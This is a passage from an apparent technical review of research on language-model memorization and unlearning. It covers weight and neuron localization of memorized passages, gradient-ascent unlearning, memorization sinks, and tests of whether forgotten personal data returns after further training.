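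The clearest evidence that a model can recite less without losing ability comes from an experiment that wasn't designed for unlearning. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Pythia models generate text without any prompt and then trained each model on its own output. They tested for memorization using 50-token prefixes from 40,000 passages in the original training data.

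In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the number of recited prose passages fell from about 540 to 34. Scores on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag rose by about 2.5 and 1.5 points, and two other benchmarks showed the same pattern. The model also gave lower probability to the true continuations, so the change affected more than its single most likely output. This fits Sakarvadia and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on other text removed planted sequences without harm.

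The result depended on the settings, however. With a learning rate ten times lower, the same model barely changed. At the higher rate, a 1-billion-parameter model almost stopped reciting prose, but its benchmark scores rose at first and then declined. Recitation of computer code fell by only about half in both models. All four benchmarks are multiple-choice, so they would probably miss the kind of arithmetic errors that Merullo and colleagues found. Alemohammad and colleagues did not try altered prompts. Their training also has no forget set, so a developer could not use it to remove one chosen passage and keep the rest.

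## Whether finding the responsible weights makes removal feasible

To remove one passage and keep everything else, a developer needs to know which weights to change. Stoehr and colleagues looked for such weights in GPT-Neo 125M, using the 442 paragraphs the model could reproduce in full. For each weight, they computed the gradient of the prediction loss, which measures how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly.

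### Weights that influence recitation

Overall, gradients were larger for paragraphs the model had not memorized, because it predicted them worse. In the lower layers, however, gradients were larger for memorized paragraphs, which fits the signs of storage that Huang and colleagues found there. Attention head 2 in layer 1 stood out. It attends mostly to rare words such as "Washington" or "Subscribe", and recitation often depends on such words. In one paragraph, replacing "email" with a random token shortened the exact match by 45 tokens, even though the word came about 20 tokens before the continuation.

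The head may therefore help the model recognize a passage rather than store its text. Stoehr and colleagues' own experiments with swapped hidden states pointed to other components that also matter. Dentan and colleagues note that Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) reduced recitation by switching off attention in the highest layers, at the opposite end of the model.

Stoehr and colleagues then tested whether changing only the high-gradient weights would make the model forget the paragraphs. They used gradient ascent with a KL penalty, as in the KL minimization that *TOFU* lists, with paragraphs the model had not memorized as the retain set. They ran three versions of ten training steps each, changing either all the weights, the 0.1% with the largest gradients, or a random 0.1%.

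Changing only the high-gradient weights suppressed the memorized paragraphs more than changing all the weights did, and it altered the other paragraphs less. Changing random weights did not work. Even so, the researchers found it difficult to remove memorized paragraphs without changing the others. Replacing a memorized paragraph with an alternative that the model had written after one word of the prefix was changed was harder than suppressing it.

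The failure of the random weights is weaker evidence than it looks. If g_i is the gradient for weight i and Δw_i is the amount it moves, a small edit changes the loss by roughly

$$\Delta L \approx \sum_i g_i\,\Delta w_i$$

The training algorithm, Adam, moves weights by similar amounts whether their gradients are large or small. Changing the weights with the largest gradients therefore has the largest effect almost by definition, whether those weights store the passage or just carry signals used to recite it. The comparison with training all the weights is more informative, because it shows that changing a few weights can do less damage than changing all of them.

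The choice of weights also did not account for their role in other text. Before the first step, the edited model is identical to the original, so the KL penalty and its gradient are both zero. The selected 0.1% are thus the weights with the most influence on the memorized paragraphs, however much other text depends on them. Sakarvadia and colleagues' BalancedSubnet avoids this problem by considering other text when choosing weights. Changing influential weights also did not remove the paragraphs permanently, since shifted prompts brought much of the text back in Huang and colleagues' stress tests.

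### Neurons that serve several passages

A weight can influence a passage without being safe to delete. Chang and colleagues built one benchmark to test whether localization methods find the right neurons and another to test whether deleting the neurons they find removes a passage without other damage.

For the first benchmark, the researchers made models memorize 156 new sentences in weights they had chosen. The sentences defined things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they picked a random 0.1% or 1% of the columns v_i in the MLP layers and trained only those until the model had memorized it. Each column belongs to one neuron, so they knew which neurons a localization method ought to find.

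The best method, Hard Concrete, trains a mask over the neurons and pushes each neuron's mask value towards fully on or fully off. When 0.1% of the neurons in Pythia-6.9B held the new sentence, the top 0.5% in Hard Concrete's ranking included 82% of them, compared with 0.5% for a random selection of the same size. But Hard Concrete's selection was five times as large as the set of neurons that held the sentence, so only about one in six of the selected neurons held it.

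The deletion benchmark uses passages that the models memorized in ordinary training. It switches off the neurons selected for one passage, then measures how many tokens of the passage's continuation the model still predicts correctly, given the true text before each one. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 0.5% of the neurons lowered accuracy on the target passage by 57.7 percentage points and on other memorized passages by 14.7. With 0.1% of the neurons, the drops were 29.2 and 3.8 points. Switching off random neurons made almost no difference.

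Integrated gradients, which adds up each neuron's gradients as its activation rises from zero to its normal value, did less harm to the other passages. When the team switched off 0.5% of the neurons, accuracy on those passages fell by 4.9 points, but accuracy on the target fell by only 32.3 points.

Perplexity on random training text rose by just 0.52 after the larger Hard Concrete edit. Accuracy and perplexity are hard to compare, but this suggests the neurons mattered more for memorized passages than for language in general.

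In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the other passages damaged by deleting neurons were often related to the target. Deleting neurons for one postal address damaged the model's memory of other addresses, and there was similar overlap among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. The researchers found web pages that quoted several of these works together, so the model may have learned them together. They leave open whether the model shares neurons between related passages or the method fails to find the neurons specific to each one. If the method fails to find them, better localization would help. If the neurons are shared, deleting them can't remove one passage without damaging related ones, although editing individual weights might.

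Chang and colleagues also found that memorized information is spread over many layers. Switching off a few neurons in each of 47 layers of GPT-2 XL erased a passage more effectively than switching off the same total number in a single layer. The one exception was layer 1, but switching off neurons there also badly damaged other memorized passages.

### Why natural text may be harder to remove

Ordinary prose seems harder to remove cleanly than random strings. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, trained models with 344 million parameters on TinyStories, a dataset of simple short stories. In one version, 100 stories appeared 128 times each and 20,000 others appeared once. In the other, the repeated stories had strings of random tokens attached. The researchers then used Hard Concrete and integrated gradients to choose which neurons to switch off.

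With both methods, removing the ordinary stories harmed the model's predictions on new stories more than removing the random strings did. The difference was larger for integrated gradients, which removed the random strings very effectively but worked poorly on the stories. This is a reason to be cautious about Sakarvadia and colleagues' good results on planted noise. However, the repeated stories made up about 39% of all the stories the model read, counting repetitions, so its general ability probably depended on them far more than a large model's ability depends on any one passage.

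Ghosal and colleagues explain the result with a theorem about a much simpler system, a two-layer linear network trained to minimize squared error. Each input has one part that carries general features and another unique to the example. Let W* be the weight matrix with the smallest sum of squared entries among those that fit every example but one, and let Δ be the change in output needed to memorize the remaining example.

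The network could keep this example separate by adding a component that responds only to its unique part. It could also make small changes to the k components it already uses for general features and add one small new component. The sizes of these two solutions are

$$\|W_{\text{separate}}\|^2 = \|W^*\|^2 + \|\Delta\|^2$$

$$\|W_{\text{shared}}\|^2 \le \|W^*\|^2 + \frac{2\|\Delta\|}{k+1}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i + \frac{\|\Delta\|^2}{k+1}$$

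where σ_i is the strength of each existing component. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ‖Δ‖ is 2, k is 9 and the strengths add up to 0.5. The separate solution adds 4 to the squared size, and the shared one adds at most 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. Many small changes are cheaper than one large change because the cost depends on their squares. From a suitable starting point, training this kind of network leads to the smallest solution that fits the data, so it will not choose the separate one.

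The proof requires the existing components to be weak and the needed change to be large. It also assumes that a shared solution exists and still fits every other example exactly. That is a strong assumption, because changing components that other examples use would normally change their predictions too. The theorem rules out only complete separation and gives no estimate of how much overlap to expect in a transformer. Eichin and colleagues stopped recitation in Pythia with a tiny edit, which suggests that the overlap in a real model can be quite limited.

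### When the location is known

Even knowing exactly which weights store a passage might not help with unlearning it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested this on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using TOFU's questions about invented authors. They first compared three localization methods with random selection, using each to choose which 10% of the columns in the MLP layers to train. Random selection gave the best trade-off between forgetting and retention in both models.

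The localization methods might simply have chosen badly, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which they knew the right answer:

1. They trained each model on the facts it should keep.
2. They taught it the facts it should later forget by changing only a random 10% of the MLP columns.
3. They applied unlearning either to those columns or to a different random 10%.

Targeting the true location instead of a random one made no detectable difference with any of the four unlearning methods tested. With negative preference optimization on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the trade-off score was 0.619 for the true location and 0.625 for the random one. Changes in one part of a model can evidently compensate for what another part has stored.

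But compensation may leave the stored information in place, in which case it suppresses the information rather than removing it. A model can even recite less without any change to its weights. Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025), in *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*, reduced Gemma's recitation of the opening lines of famous novels by adding a vector to its hidden states. Lee and colleagues' scores measure what the model outputs after unlearning, so we can't tell from them whether later training would bring the facts back.

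Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LACUNA* with models of 1 and 7 billion parameters. They planted the personal details of invented people, such as email addresses and phone numbers, in known weights. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Training on a group's details could change only that group's weights, while training on ordinary text could change any of them. Three groups then became the forget set and the other three the retain set.

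They measured an unlearning method's precision as the probability that a random weight from the forget set's locations has a higher change score than a random weight from elsewhere, so 0.5 is chance. They tested three existing methods, including SimNPO, which is a variant of negative preference optimization. The other two, AlphaEdit and MemFlex, select parts of the model to edit. They compared these with OracleGrad, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. OracleGrad can change only the weights where the forget set is stored. The table gives results for email addresses. "Tokens correct" is the share of tokens in the supposedly forgotten addresses that the model still predicted, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

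| Method | Precision, 1B | Tokens correct, 1B | MMLU change, 1B | Tokens correct, 7B | MMLU change, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | +0.1 | 37.1% | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | −1.5 | 1.6% | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | −1.8 | 9.8% | −28.8 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | −1.2 | 1.6% | −1.5 |

OracleGrad's high precision is expected, since it can't change any other weights. The more important result is that such a simple method made the model forget so much with so little loss of general ability. Across the four kinds of personal data, SimNPO lowered the larger model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, while OracleGrad never lowered it by more than 1.5.

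Precision doesn't explain everything, however. MemFlex made the larger model forget the email addresses as thoroughly as OracleGrad did and lowered its MMLU score no more, although MemFlex's precision was at chance. But it left the model assigning almost no probability to the answers it should have kept.

To see whether the details could return, Boglioni and colleagues trained the unlearned models further on other people's personal data, then asked about each forgotten person 200 times. Many email addresses came back after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, some after SimNPO, and the fewest after OracleGrad. For phone and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO resisted this attack just as well as OracleGrad.

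These results don't contradict Lee and colleagues', because knowing which weights are responsible might make no difference to immediate outputs but still make forgetting more durable. OracleGrad's advantage may not come from location alone, though, because OracleGrad and SimNPO differ in their training objectives as well as in the weights they change. Applying OracleGrad's training method to an equal number of random weights would settle this, but Boglioni and colleagues didn't run that comparison.

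Both teams also created the locations themselves and used short facts instead of long passages. *LACUNA* is evidence that knowing a location can help when one exists, but ordinary training may never confine a passage to a small set of weights.

### Creating a location during training

Boglioni and colleagues suggest that developers who train on sensitive data might confine it to chosen weights from the start. Ghosal and colleagues had tried the obvious way to do this. They divided the MLP neurons into two groups and updated one only on repeated stories and the other only on all other stories.

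This made the model worse at predicting new stories even before any neurons were removed, because the general neurons could not learn from the repeated stories. Removing the memorization neurons did further harm, which grew as training went on. Both groups had been active throughout training, so the general neurons had come to rely on the memorization neurons' output. Knowing exactly which weights had learned the repeated text therefore did not make them safe to delete.

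Their alternative, memorization sinks, trains most neurons on all text but sets aside a pool of extra neurons. Each sequence activates its own fixed subset of the pool every time it appears. Between repetitions, training on other text partly erases what the shared neurons have learned about the sequence. The neurons in its subset are active less often for other text, so they retain more. The shared neurons also learn to work with different subsets, so they depend less on any one subset. After training, the developer deletes the whole pool.

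The experiments used models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained mostly on web text with some repeated stories. Under standard training, the loss on repeated stories was about 200 times lower than on unseen ones. Deleting the sinks closed more than half of that gap. The models still predicted unseen stories about as well as, or better than, models trained on each story only once, so they kept the general benefit of repetition.

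This is the best evidence that training can make memorized text easier to remove, but it doesn't help with models that already exist. A substantial part of the gap remained, and the researchers measured loss but didn't test whether altered prompts could still extract the stories. Because they deleted the entire pool, they also didn't show that a developer could remove one passage and keep the others.

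The method also depends on identifying repetitions of the same text. In smaller tests it still worked when 10% of repetitions had the wrong label, but it became much less effective at 50%. In the larger models, a code computed from a document's exact tokens determined which neurons it switched on, so a copy with one changed word would normally switch on a different subset. Near-copies like those in Liu and colleagues' experiment could therefore spread the same text over many subsets and into the shared neurons.
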